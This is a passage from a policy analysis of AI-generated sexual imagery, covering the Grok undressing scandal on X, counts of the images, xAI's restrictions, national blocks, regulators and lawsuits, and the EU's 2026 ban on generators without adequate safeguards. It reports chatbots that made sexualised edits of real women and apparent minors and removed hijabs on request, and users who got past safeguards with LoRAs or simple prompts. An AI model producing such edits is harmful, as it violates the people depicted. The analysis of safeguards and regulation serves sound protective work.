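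Other proposals focus on different stages. Pfefferkorn mentions a US Senate bill meant to keep abuse images out of training data, but keeping them out would not show a developer what the finished model can do. The *Anderegg* ruling does not help American developers with testing, because it concerns one person's possession at home and leaves production a crime. AISI and Thorn have published a voluntary protocol for developers and sites that host models. It covers design, monitoring and access, and lists reliable detection of CSAM in training data and generated images as an unsolved problem.

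AISI accepts that even with stronger testing powers, checks before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models.

### Could synthetic images divert offenders from abuse?

Some people argue that wholly synthetic images could reduce abuse by giving offenders a substitute. The Supreme Court used a version of this argument in 2002. It reasoned that if synthetic and real images were interchangeable, synthetic ones would drive real ones off the market, because few pornographers would risk prosecution for abusing a child when a computer image would do.

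The opposite view is that the pictures make abuse more likely. The IWF says they can increase the risk that a viewer will go on to abuse a child, and the UK government says they normalise abuse.

The *Anderegg* judges called the evidence they reviewed "inconclusive", and it supports neither view. A 2021 study by the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of people sentenced federally for possessing abuse images had engaged in "aggravating conduct" before or at the same time. That overlap is large, but the study covers only people who were caught and doesn't show which behaviour led to the other. The same commission had written in 2012 that, according to most research at the time, viewing such images does not cause people with no other risk factors to commit sex offences. A 2009 paper on sexual fantasies could not establish whether fantasies encourage acts, replay earlier acts, or share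 a cause with them, such as a strong sex drive.

None of those findings tests diversion directly. A direct test would compare people who had access to synthetic images with similar people who did not, and no researcher could lawfully or ethically supply the images. The Supreme Court's prediction can at least be checked against later events. Images that IWF's analysts cannot tell from photographs now exist, but real images have not disappeared. In 2025, 99% of the abuse images on which IWF acted were not AI-generated. This is only weak evidence against diversion, because old photographs circulate for decades (one child's have appeared in reports to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times), and the number in circulation is a poor measure of how many children are being abused now.

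The diversion argument also does not apply to pictures of real children or to models trained on records of abuse, because both harm real victims even if they satisfy the viewer. Synthetic images would not remove every motive for offending either. The UK government's factsheet says that some offenders are motivated by money, and that others may abuse children to gain admission to closed groups.

Generated images might divert some people from offending but increase offending by others, and present evidence can't show which effect is larger. If diversion were ever shown to work, it would bear on whether to punish private possession, or perhaps on supervised treatment. It would hardly justify supplying the images through a public generator, whose operator wouldn't know who was asking for them or whom they would be used against.

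### What blocking at a hosted generator achieves

A hosted generator's filters don't affect a person who runs an open-weight model at home. IWF's analysts say that skilled and patient people made many of the images they see, and a refusal from ChatGPT would do little to stop them. For committed offenders, the displaced share in the formula for harm averted may be close to 100%.

Researchers cited in the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* say that casual users are easier to stop and that some of them are children. Users made images of minors with Grok, a popular hosted tool that didn't reliably refuse such requests.

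When a hosted system blocks a request, the provider also learns that someone tried, a benefit the formula leaves out. The provider can then close the account, send a report to NCMEC or, as OpenAI now does, refer the user to specialist help. The 30,000 reports of attempted generation in 2025 came from systems that someone was monitoring. When people move to private models, providers lose that information, even if the number of pictures stays the same.

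People who generate images privately may be detected when they share them. The investigation of Anderegg began when Meta reported images sent through Instagram, although he had allegedly made them with an open-weight model. For people who share nothing, the law is the only remaining safeguard. Britain's new offence lets police pursue someone who has a model optimised for making abuse images even if they find no images, but they still need a reason to search the computer.

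## Grok: sexualised edits of real people's photographs

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, runs on xAI's own computers, so the company could have checked every request before making a picture. For months, xAI did little to block requests from users of X, the social network it also owns, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok's account published the results. Between January and March 2026, xAI added restrictions in three steps. Because the pictures on X were public, outsiders could count them before and after some of these steps, which makes the episode the closest thing there is to an open test of blocking at a hosted generator.

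### From scattered edits to millions

Grok has been able to make images since August 2024. Reports first appeared in May 2025 that it would swap a woman's clothes for a bikini or lingerie on request. In August 2025, xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content, according to TechSpot.

The surge came more than half a year after those first reports. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images of all kinds posted by Grok's account in the nine days before 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting on that date, about 14 times as many.

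X had launched a new image-editing feature, according to The Journal, and on 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The effects of the two are hard to separate. But Grok could already undress women in photographs in May, so a new ability doesn't explain the surge, which probably came from easier editing and publicity.

Someone who uses a nudify app has to find it, often pay for it, save the victim's photograph and upload it. On X, a user only had to type a short reply under a stranger's photograph, and Grok's account posted the edited version in the same thread. People already used Grok mostly by replying to other people's posts. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the Paris non-profit AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account in the last week of December. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of the replies were to someone else's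 post. At least a quarter of the 50,000 posts were requests for a picture.

Posting the results publicly also made the harm worse, because the woman in the photograph and everyone who followed her could see the fake. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualised picture of herself. Each picture also showed other users what they could ask for.

Most of the people in the pictures were not famous. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to sort 20,000 of Grok's images, and it recognised a public figure in only 6%. Gemini would miss minor celebrities, but the share is still far lower than on model hubs, where add-ons for generating a particular person's face are mostly of famous women. Grok needed only one photograph, which the victim had usually posted herself.

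Google's and OpenAI's chatbots, like xAI's, had weak filters. In December 2025, WIRED found that users could get both chatbots to edit photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis with simple requests, as Mwende reported in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (2025). Both chatbots return images privately, so outsiders can't count the images.

### What xAI said it allowed

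In January 2026 X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, non-consensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. A spokesperson said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X would remove the content, suspend the account permanently and work with the police where necessary.

This policy makes the user responsible and takes effect after the picture exists, whereas OpenAI checks both the request and the finished picture before the user sees anything. The threat of punishment also covered only illegal content, and a picture of a woman in a bikini she never wore may be legal in many places. The promise about "unwanted sexual content" was broader, but to keep it, the operator would have to ask the people pictured whether they object or refuse all such edits of real people.

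xAI had few people to enforce any of this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's users at 83.5 million a month by the end of that year.

On 2 January Musk wrote that he couldn't stop laughing at a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini. Journalists who asked xAI for comment got an automatic reply, "Legacy Media Lies". The nearest thing to an admission in those first days was a post from Grok's own account that read "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). A chatbot will produce such a sentence in response to a leading question, so the post is poor evidence that anyone at xAI had identified or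 fixed anything.

### Four counts of the pictures

The figures that newspapers and politicians quote come from four separate counts, which covered different days and used different definitions.

Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" pictures an hour over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Conger and colleagues looked only for sexual pictures of women. They ran 525,000 of Grok's images through one AI model that detected women and another that judged whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that Musk unsuccessfully sued in 2023 and that still faces his appeal, took a random sample of 20,000 images. It counted a picture as sexualised if it showed a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look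 sexual. Bouchaud asked Gemini whether each person was in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini.

| Count | Days covered | What it counted | Share of Grok's images | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 5–6 January | Suggestive or nudified pictures | 85% | 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December – 8 January | Sexual pictures of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
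| CCDH | 29 December – 8 January | Sexualised pictures of anyone, including in swimwear | 65% | 3 million |
| CCDH, children only | The same | Sexualised pictures that appeared to show children | 0.5% | 23,000 |
| Bouchaud | 25 December – 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | Not estimated |

Oh's figure of 6,700 pictures an hour is the lowest of the three, though it sounds the most dramatic. The 1.8 million pictures average about 8,300 an hour over the days they cover, and the 3 million average about 11,400. If 6,700 pictures were 85% of Grok's output, Grok posted about 7,900 an hour in total, but the New York Times count implies an average of about 20,000. Either Oh chose a quiet day, or her data covered less than half of what Grok posted and 6,700 is too low.

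Oh's count was also 84 times the combined rate at the five leading deepfake websites. Those sites show only what people choose to publish, so the comparison leaves out images that nudify-app users keep on their phones or send to friends.

The CCDH totals are simple extrapolations from its sample to the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts behind them:

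12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

The first estimate is statistically reliable, because a random sample of 20,000 gives a share of 65% to within a percentage point. The second is based on only 101 pictures, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. That range also assumes CCDH judged every age correctly, which can't be done reliably from pictures of teenagers.

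The definitions matter more than the sampling. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count as sexualised under CCDH's definition but not under Conger and colleagues'. None of the counts measures how many of the people pictured had agreed to the edit, and some users were certainly altering pictures of themselves or joking with friends. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) refers to news reports of "millions of sexually explicit deepfakes", but CCDH's 3 million include people in swimwear. The 1.8 million is the safest figure for women, but it may well be too low, because the New York Times article links to OpenAI's moderation tool, which missed most of the milder sexual pictures when Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested it.

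In Bouchaud's study, Gemini classified 2% of the 20,000 images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or under, in any kind of clothing. Some of the children in these images looked younger than five. Bouchaud then checked the 400 by hand and found 30 young women or girls in minimal attire, which is 0.15% of the full sample and less than a third of CCDH's rate. The two results don't contradict each other, because most of Bouchaud's data came from before the surge and CCDH used a wider definition.

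CCDH's figure of 23,000 pictures is a central estimate, though Vergnolle gives it as a minimum. Vergnolle also calls the pictures child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but CCDH's category includes children in swimwear, which some countries' CSAM laws would not cover. Even so, producing these pictures was a serious failure for a mainstream product.

On 14 January Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". CCDH's count doesn't disprove this, because it includes sexualised images without nudity. Content from Grok's separate website and app is harder to reconcile with his statement. AI Forensics examined about 800 recovered items from there and told WIRED that almost 10% were photorealistic and showed very young people in sexual activity. The items were not a random sample, and "very young" may not always mean under 18, but the group reported suspected cases to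 the French authorities.

### Three restrictions

On 9 January, or 8 January by some accounts, X stopped Grok's account from making pictures in public replies for users without a paid subscription. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images. Futurism pointed out at the time that the restriction didn't depend on what users asked for. It would block a free user's request for a birthday card but allow a subscriber's request to undress a colleague. Free users could also still edit photographs outside public replies, using a button on X or Grok's app or website.

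The paywall may have deterred some people because a subscription links an account to a payment card. It certainly excluded people who wouldn't pay a few dollars to make a joke or act on a cruel impulse. These casual users may have been a large share of those involved, since Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 accounts.

**No revealing edits of real people.** On 14 January X announced that nobody could use Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This was the first restriction based on content, and it seems to have worked on X. In AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), around half of the sampled images from Grok's account in late December showed people in minimal attire, compared with fewer than 10% on 13 and 14 January. The number of such pictures must have fallen by an even larger proportion, because the paywall had already cut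 the total.

However, the second sample was taken the day before the announcement and on the day itself, so most of the improvement probably happened before X announced anything. xAI may have quietly tightened its filters after the first complaints. The paywall could have excluded the people most likely to make such requests, or users may have grown more careful once newspapers and police took an interest. A filter seems the most likely cause of such a large, sudden fall, but the two samples can't prove it.

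A week after the announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Any filter will allow some images close to those it blocks, and some users will settle for them. That still helps the victim if the user would otherwise have put her in a transparent bikini.

The announcement did not cover the app and website. In late January, both still let people make sexual pictures in private, and CBS News reported that verified users could also still do so on X. AI Forensics found far more explicit pictures on the app and website than on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. On 19 January, it was still finding pictures of people it suspected were minors.

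The explicit pictures on the website after X announced the new rule don't show displacement, with users moving from the public account to the private app, because WIRED had described such pictures there a week before the announcement. Testing for displacement would require the number of sexual edits in the app before and after 14 January, and only xAI has those records.

Even users who did move from X to the app would cause a different kind of harm. Pictures made in the app don't appear under the victim's post, and many are probably never shared. But they can be much more explicit than anything Grok's account would post, and the victim may learn of them only when they reach her school or employer. The restriction on X removed most of the public humiliation, but users could still make the worst pictures with the same company's other products.

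By 19 March xAI had limited Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, to paying subscribers on the website and the app too. This closed the free route that the January paywall had left open, but like that paywall, it applied regardless of content. There seems to be no published count of sexualised edits from before and after the change.

People were still using Grok to make sexual fakes by then. In the Tech Transparency Project's April test, another company's app made nudes with Grok. On 11 June, WIRED reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women. Some of these may have been old images that nobody had removed, so the report is better evidence of poor clean-up than of a continuing surge. There is even less evidence for the second half of 2026.

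Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into non-consensual sexual images on the site. He also points out that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok, with posts inviting people to see a neighbour or "a girl you know" without clothes. A user whose request Grok refused could have found such a post without leaving X.

### Blocks in three countries

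Three South-East Asian governments cut off Grok altogether for a short time.

| Country | Blocked | Restored | Length | What changed before access returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 1 February | 22 days | Unclear |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | 12 days | X said it had added safety measures |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | 5 days | xAI promised to remove certain tools over child-safety concerns |

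A national block is the least targeted measure in this case, because it also stops people who use the chatbot for homework or translation. Its main value is as leverage, since the company loses users until it offers a concession. The loss of card payments put similar pressure on Civitai.

It is unclear how much the governments gained by blocking Grok. Malaysia's "additional safety measures" may have been the restriction that X had announced for all users on 14 January. That announcement came four days after Indonesia's block, but also two days after Britain opened an investigation and on the same day California opened one, so it can't be attributed to the blocks alone.

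The Philippine case is clearer. The government acted after the announcement and still got a further promise within five days, apparently because it could name the specific tools it objected to. It is unclear whether anyone checked that the tools had been removed.

Three American senators and a coalition of advocacy groups also asked Apple and Google in January to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Both companies had rules against such apps, but Grok still had a mobile app in March. A store loses almost nothing by removing a little-known face-swapping app, but removing X would anger millions of customers who use it for news.

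### Regulators' cases

Official investigations have moved more slowly than the blocks. By early December 2026, only Canada's had ended in public findings.

| Authority | Opened in 2026 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | 14 January | No outcome reported |
| Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator | 12 January | Open, with a narrower scope since October |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 15 January | Found violations on 11 June |
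| European Commission | 26 January | Undecided |
| Britain's Information Commissioner's Office | 3 February | No outcome reported |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commission | February | No outcome reported |

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that X and xAI had both broken the country's privacy law for private companies. He investigated whether the companies had valid consent to use people's personal information to make deepfakes. This approach has an advantage over rules on publishing because it applies when the picture is made, even if no one shares it.

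Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend the tool until they had proper safeguards, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. xAI accepted only some of the recommendations, and BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that the commissioner considered the violation ongoing. Under the present law, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada cannot fine companies or order them to comply, and it called for both powers in the news release.

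Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in extreme cases ask a court to block a site, but its powers cover only part of what Grok does. The Online Safety Act mainly regulates services where users share content with each other. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a picture someone makes alone with a chatbot is generally outside the Act unless it is pornographic, and even then the Act requires only an age check. Ofcom therefore couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, where xAI's own restrictions were also weakest.

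On 17 February Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October Ofcom dropped the parts of its case about protecting children from legal pornography, to concentrate on illegal content. It had found that accounts without a completed age check could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes no other concrete change, and Ofcom says this one was not directly related to the reports about Grok that led to the case. As of October, Ofcom had issued no provisional finding.

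The European Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before it built Grok into the network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to look for such risks themselves. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok as a possible risk. In one of them, X rated the spread of CSAM on its network as a "low risk item".

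Vergnolle concludes that Europe should enforce its existing rules before adding new ones. Her argument is persuasive for Grok's public account, which was plainly part of X. It is weaker for the standalone app and website, which xAI could argue are not part of a very large platform. She treats Grok in all its forms as either part of X or a system related to it, and the Commission's decision should show whether that reading holds. The EU's new ban on nudifying systems applies to the generator itself, so it does not depend on Grok's relationship to X.

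Ireland's privacy regulator has a role beyond Ireland because X's European company is Irish. It is asking whether X had a legal basis for using people's photographs, designed the feature to protect those people and assessed the risks beforehand. Irish police are also investigating individual complaints about pictures made with Grok. They had 200 cases by 14 January and 244 by early March, around half of them about CSAM.

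French prosecutors have gone furthest in pursuing the people in charge. They searched X's Paris offices in February and summoned Musk to a hearing in April, which he did not attend. In March Le Monde reported that they suspected him of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. On 6 January X's head of product had posted that the network's engagement had just reached the highest level in its history. The post did not mention the pictures, and it shows a possible commercial benefit without establishing that anyone planned it.

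### Lawsuits

Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, was the first prominent plaintiff. She sued xAI in New York on 15 January, after reporting that users had made sexualised pictures from her photographs, including one taken when she was a child. A proposed class action followed the same month. In March three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in California over abuse images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them, and the city of Baltimore sued under consumer-protection law. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued in June for misuse of private information.

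None of these cases appears to have reached a judgment. They all face the difficulty of holding the company liable for something a user requested. Under X's stated policy, the user is the offender. Some plaintiffs argue that the harm occurs as soon as the system makes the picture, so a court should judge the system's design as it would a dangerous product's. An amended complaint accuses xAI of leaving out "industry-standard guardrails", and a lawsuit reported in September alleges that the company trained Grok on CSAM.

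The product argument has some force because xAI's own account published the pictures, and the company sharply reduced their number within two weeks once it tried. xAI could reply that no filter is perfect and that rival chatbots also made bikini edits. A court would then have to decide how good a filter must be, which is difficult when companies publish so few comparable test results. The Tennessee teenagers are also asking for an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such images. Such an order could cover the app and the website as well as X.

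## The European Union's ban of December 2026 on generators without adequate safeguards

When the Grok pictures appeared, no EU law explicitly banned generators that make fake nudes, so regulators had to use laws on personal data and large platforms. By 20 January 2026 the European Commission was considering a ban, as Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU mulling ban on AI-generated non-consensual sexual images, tech chief says*. The European Parliament approved one in June by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

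The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026, adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists banned uses of AI such as social scoring. One concerns non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and the other child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Both have applied only since 2 December 2026, so there are no enforcement results yet.

The prohibitions cover placing an AI system on the EU market, putting it into service, and using it. A company can therefore break the law by releasing a generator without adequate safeguards, before anyone has found or reported an image made with it.

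### What the ban covers

The first prohibition applies to systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. The recitals, the introductory paragraphs of the regulation, explain most of these terms.

"Realistic" refers to how the person looks or sounds, so a cartoon doesn't count, even a cruel one. The setting doesn't have to be believable, so a photorealistic nude of a politician on the moon counts. The body doesn't have to match the person's real one.

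The ban covers images of adults only if the person is identifiable, so providers can still offer nudes of invented adults. It protects private individuals as much as celebrities. But a generator usually can't tell real people from invented ones, so a cautious provider may refuse all photorealistic nudity.

The intimate parts are the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. Sexually explicit activity counts even if none of these is visible.

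Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and must cover the particular picture. A woman who posts a beach photograph has not agreed to a generated nude, and neither has a performer who sells real nudes of herself. A provider may offer a tool for making realistic nudes of consenting people if it has a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. ClothOff's terms would fall well short of this requirement because they only tell customers not to upload other people's pictures without consent.

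The ban doesn't cover edits to an existing intimate picture that neither make it more revealing nor change the sexual activity in it. The recital's examples include changing the background, increasing the contrast and adding a text heading. This protects ordinary photo editors, but it also means that someone could add a victim's name to a real nude without breaking this rule. Other laws may still apply to sharing the picture.

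The second prohibition covers systems that generate CSAM, including wholly synthetic material. The child need not be identifiable, and consent is irrelevant. There is an exception where national law recognises a right to make or handle the material, and the European Parliament and Council give testing a system's compliance as a legitimate example. This could make it easier for developers to test for CSAM, but only in countries whose law recognises such a right.

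### What makes a safeguard adequate

A provider breaks the law in either of two situations. In the first, making the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. In the second, the provider had some other purpose, but both of the following are true:

1. The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or features, and a user can get it without significant technical modification.
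2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears about.

The second situation matters most for general image generators, since nearly all of them could produce a nude if nothing blocked it. The regulation doesn't forbid developers to build this capability, only to release it without adequate safeguards.

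The regulation's most detailed guidance on safeguards is in recital 12, which lists measures a provider could use, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and generated images, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. These closely match the technical blocks that Stability AI, OpenAI and Google have tried. The measures have to be reasonable for the system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material, given the misuse that the provider knows of or could foresee, including simple ways around the safeguards.

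None of this sets an acceptable failure rate. Providers can fairly complain that they risk the heaviest fines in the AI Act without knowing whether one failure in 200 hostile prompts is acceptable, or one in 20. Leaving a percentage out of the law is reasonable, because failure rates depend so much on the test, as OpenAI's two different results for the same generator showed. But regulators could standardize the test instead. If they gave every provider the same hidden prompts and published the results, companies could check what "state of the art" means.

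In *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the European Commission announced draft guidelines on how the bans apply, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Providers must comply with the bans even though the guidelines are not yet final.

The reference to the state of the art also means the standard should rise over time. If most large providers learn to stop a certain kind of edit, a competitor that still allows it will find it hard to call its safeguards adequate. The requirement that safeguards demonstrably work should prevent companies from justifying poor filters by pointing out that every other company's are also poor.

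### A nudify tool

An app that advertises undressing people falls under the first situation, and its filters don't matter unless it can show that the people depicted agreed. A consent clause in its terms doesn't exempt it from the ban.

However, many of the apps the Tech Transparency Project tested were general photo editors, and their makers could deny that the apps were meant for making fake nudes. Such editors fall under the second situation. If a user can upload a photograph and repeatedly get a nude, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, so the developer must add safeguards that work. The Polish developer who released a stronger filter within days of the January test did roughly what the law now requires.

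The operator of the 400 disguised apps could also try to pass as a maker of language or workout apps. The disguise might delay an investigation, but it would be a poor defence because hiding the generator from app reviewers suggests that the operator knew what it was for.

An app developer often uses another company's model. The developer in Tokyo whose app made nudes with Grok would be responsible for the app, because the developer offers it under their own name. xAI would be responsible for Grok in its own products. xAI's responsibility for an app that uses its model but that it did not design is less clear.

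### A hosted generator that rarely fails

ChatGPT Images 2.5 showed a prohibited picture for 0.52% of the hostile sexual prompts in OpenAI's test. Those prompts covered sexual content in general, so the rate for nudes of real people may be higher or lower. If it were the same, about 520 of every 100,000 hostile prompts for such nudes would succeed.

Whether that breaks the law depends partly on the word "reproducible". It makes more sense to interpret it as meaning that a user is likely to succeed before the provider notices the attempts, which should rarely happen at OpenAI's rate. The word could also mean that the same request usually works, but then a system that failed one time in ten would pass, even though a user would have an even chance of success within seven tries.

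OpenAI would therefore have a strong case that its safeguards are adequate. It checks the prompt and the picture, trains the model to avoid forbidden results, publishes some test figures and can suspend users, all of which are the kinds of measures recital 12 describes. The case would weaken if outsiders found a simple way around the safeguards that worked most of the time and OpenAI did not block it, because the law also requires providers to correct misuse they have observed. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, cites OpenAI's and Google's prompt blocks as existing safeguards but says users can get around them.

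Grok's website and app still made sexual pictures after X announced its restrictions in January 2026, and they would have fared much worse under the ban. Because newspapers had described this outcome, the provider could hardly have called it unforeseeable.

### An open-weight model

The ban is hardest to comply with for developers of open-weight models, because they cannot monitor users or recall the weights. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not from the bans in Article 5.

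AlgorithmWatch, the Berlin-based group whose research X blocked, has warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Köver, the group fears that such liability would cripple free research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. A university group that publishes a model may lack the monitoring and lawyers that a large company can pay for.

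The law partly answers this objection. Safeguards only have to be reasonable for the specific system, and the European Parliament and Council say that corrective measures should take account of how the developer released it, including as open source. Köver explains that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, creates a new system and is responsible for it. The original developer is not liable for that version.

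It is hard to decide how large a modification must be to count as significant. Switching off a separate program like Stable Diffusion's original safety checker hardly qualifies, so a developer who relied on such a checker alone would probably not meet the standard today. Retraining a model on thousands of pictures is clearly significant. A LoRA lies between the two, because the modification seems significant if lawyers consider the work of making the file but trivial if they consider only the user's download of a small file.

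The second view would be much harsher on open developers, since a stranger could defeat their working safeguards by publishing a LoRA the day after release. The first view is fairer, but it leaves a gap when the LoRA's maker is anonymous and the file isn't a complete AI system. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues seem to expect this problem. *Targeted and Ignored*, their policy brief of October 2026, recommends that the ban also cover the misuse of open-weight models.

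A sensible rule would require developers to build safeguards into the model's weights that withstand ordinary use and simple changes to settings, and would leave liability for retraining with whoever does it. Neither this rule nor any other duty on developers could stop a skilled person with a home computer from removing the safeguards.

### Where "intimate" ends

The EU, Britain and the United States all define intimate images by which parts of the body a picture shows, but they differ on what counts. British law includes body parts that are visible through wet or transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. The definition in the American TAKE IT DOWN Act includes uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus and an adult woman's nipples, as well as sexual conduct. The table applies the three definitions to realistic edits of an adult woman's photograph, made without her consent and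 showing no sexual activity.

| Edit | EU ban | British definition | American definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nude | Intimate | Intimate | Intimate |
| Bare buttocks only | Intimate | Intimate | Not intimate |
| Underwear | Not intimate | Intimate | Not intimate |
| Bikini | Not intimate | Unclear | Not intimate |
| Nipples visible through clothing | Probably intimate | Intimate | Unclear |
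| Hijab removed, hair showing | Not intimate | Not intimate | Not intimate |

A company could let users put any colleague into ordinary swimwear without breaking this rule, even though bikini pictures were the main reason for the scandal that led to the ban. Most of what Grok's account posted on X would probably have been outside the ban. It would have covered the nudes on Grok's app and website, and it might cover some of the smallest bikinis, since exposed buttocks count.

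Transparent clothing is harder to classify. The regulation excludes partly nude pictures "where intimate parts are not revealed", and a nipple visible through a wet shirt has surely been revealed. But the list of intimate parts refers to "exposed" breasts, and a provider could argue that covered breasts are not exposed. The British wording avoids this argument by mentioning transparent clothing.

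Canadian criminal law has a similar list, covering nudity, exposed sexual parts and explicit sexual activity. Bill C-16, introduced in December 2025, proposed extending the offence of sharing intimate images to deepfakes. A list of body parts gives courts something definite to look for, but it omits pictures that show someone nearly nude or humiliate them in another way.

Such a list can leave out a lot, including the removal of a hijab. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) describes tests by the Guardian, which asked four chatbots to alter AI-generated portraits. ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab but refused to remove a dress. Grok offered instead to change the dress to underwear or produce a "partial reveal". Gemini at first refused to remove the hijab but did so after a further request. Claude had no image-editing tools.

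These few requests involved invented people, so they don't show how often the chatbots would make the same edits to a real woman's photograph. But the chatbots did treat nudity as the problem and a head covering as a matter of style. Grok's alternatives also closely match the EU definition, since it doesn't cover images of people in underwear.

The Guardian ran the tests after a French member of parliament, Julien Odoul, posted on X a photograph of a real Muslim woman, altered to remove her hijab and long-sleeved dress. Tech Times UK reports that it is unclear who made the picture or whether they used AI. The EU ban would not cover such a picture unless it showed intimate parts or sexual activity, although its political purpose was to expose a woman who had chosen to cover herself.

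The argument for extending the law is that a person's consent should matter more than which body parts a picture shows. For a woman who never shows her hair to strangers, a picture of her without her hijab may be a worse violation than a bikini picture is for someone who posts her own holiday photographs. The main argument against extending it is that a filter can detect exposed breasts but not what a particular person considers intimate, and that hairdressers and hat shops have ordinary reasons to edit what people wear on their heads. With fines this large, a vague rule against humiliating pictures would lead companies to refuse many harmless requests.

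Harassment law seems better suited to a case like Odoul's, since a court can consider who posted the picture and why. But the EU could include underwear in its definition, as Britain has, and still base the definition on visible facts. This would bring many more of the Grok pictures within the ban. The European Parliament and Council defend their narrower version as a justified limit on free expression because it is "closely tailored", and they want to protect uses such as clothing try-on apps. Those apps could still operate under a broader rule if customers tried clothes on pictures of themselves.

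### Who enforces the ban

National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share supervision. The AI Office alone supervises systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises systems built into very large platforms and search engines. These categories probably include ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The AI Office can therefore examine Grok's separate app and website without first deciding whether they are part of X, a question that complicates the Commission's existing case against the social network.

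Most small nudify services use somebody else's model, so national authorities are responsible for them. These services are the hardest to find, and the authorities responsible will often have the least experience of finding them. In Germany, the responsible authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecommunications and energy networks. It has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work, according to a newspaper report that Köver cites. Those staff also have to enforce the rest of the AI Act.

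The European Commission says individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or enforce the bans directly in court.

The maximum fine for large companies is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

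This rule protects start-ups from ruin, but it also protects nudify services. If ClothOff's turnover were close to its reported budget of €3 million and it counted as a small company, its maximum fine would be

7% × €3 million = €210,000

That is less than 1% of the headline figure of €35 million. For such a company, an order to withdraw the system from the market would matter more than the fine, if authorities could enforce it.

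### Operators abroad and users at home

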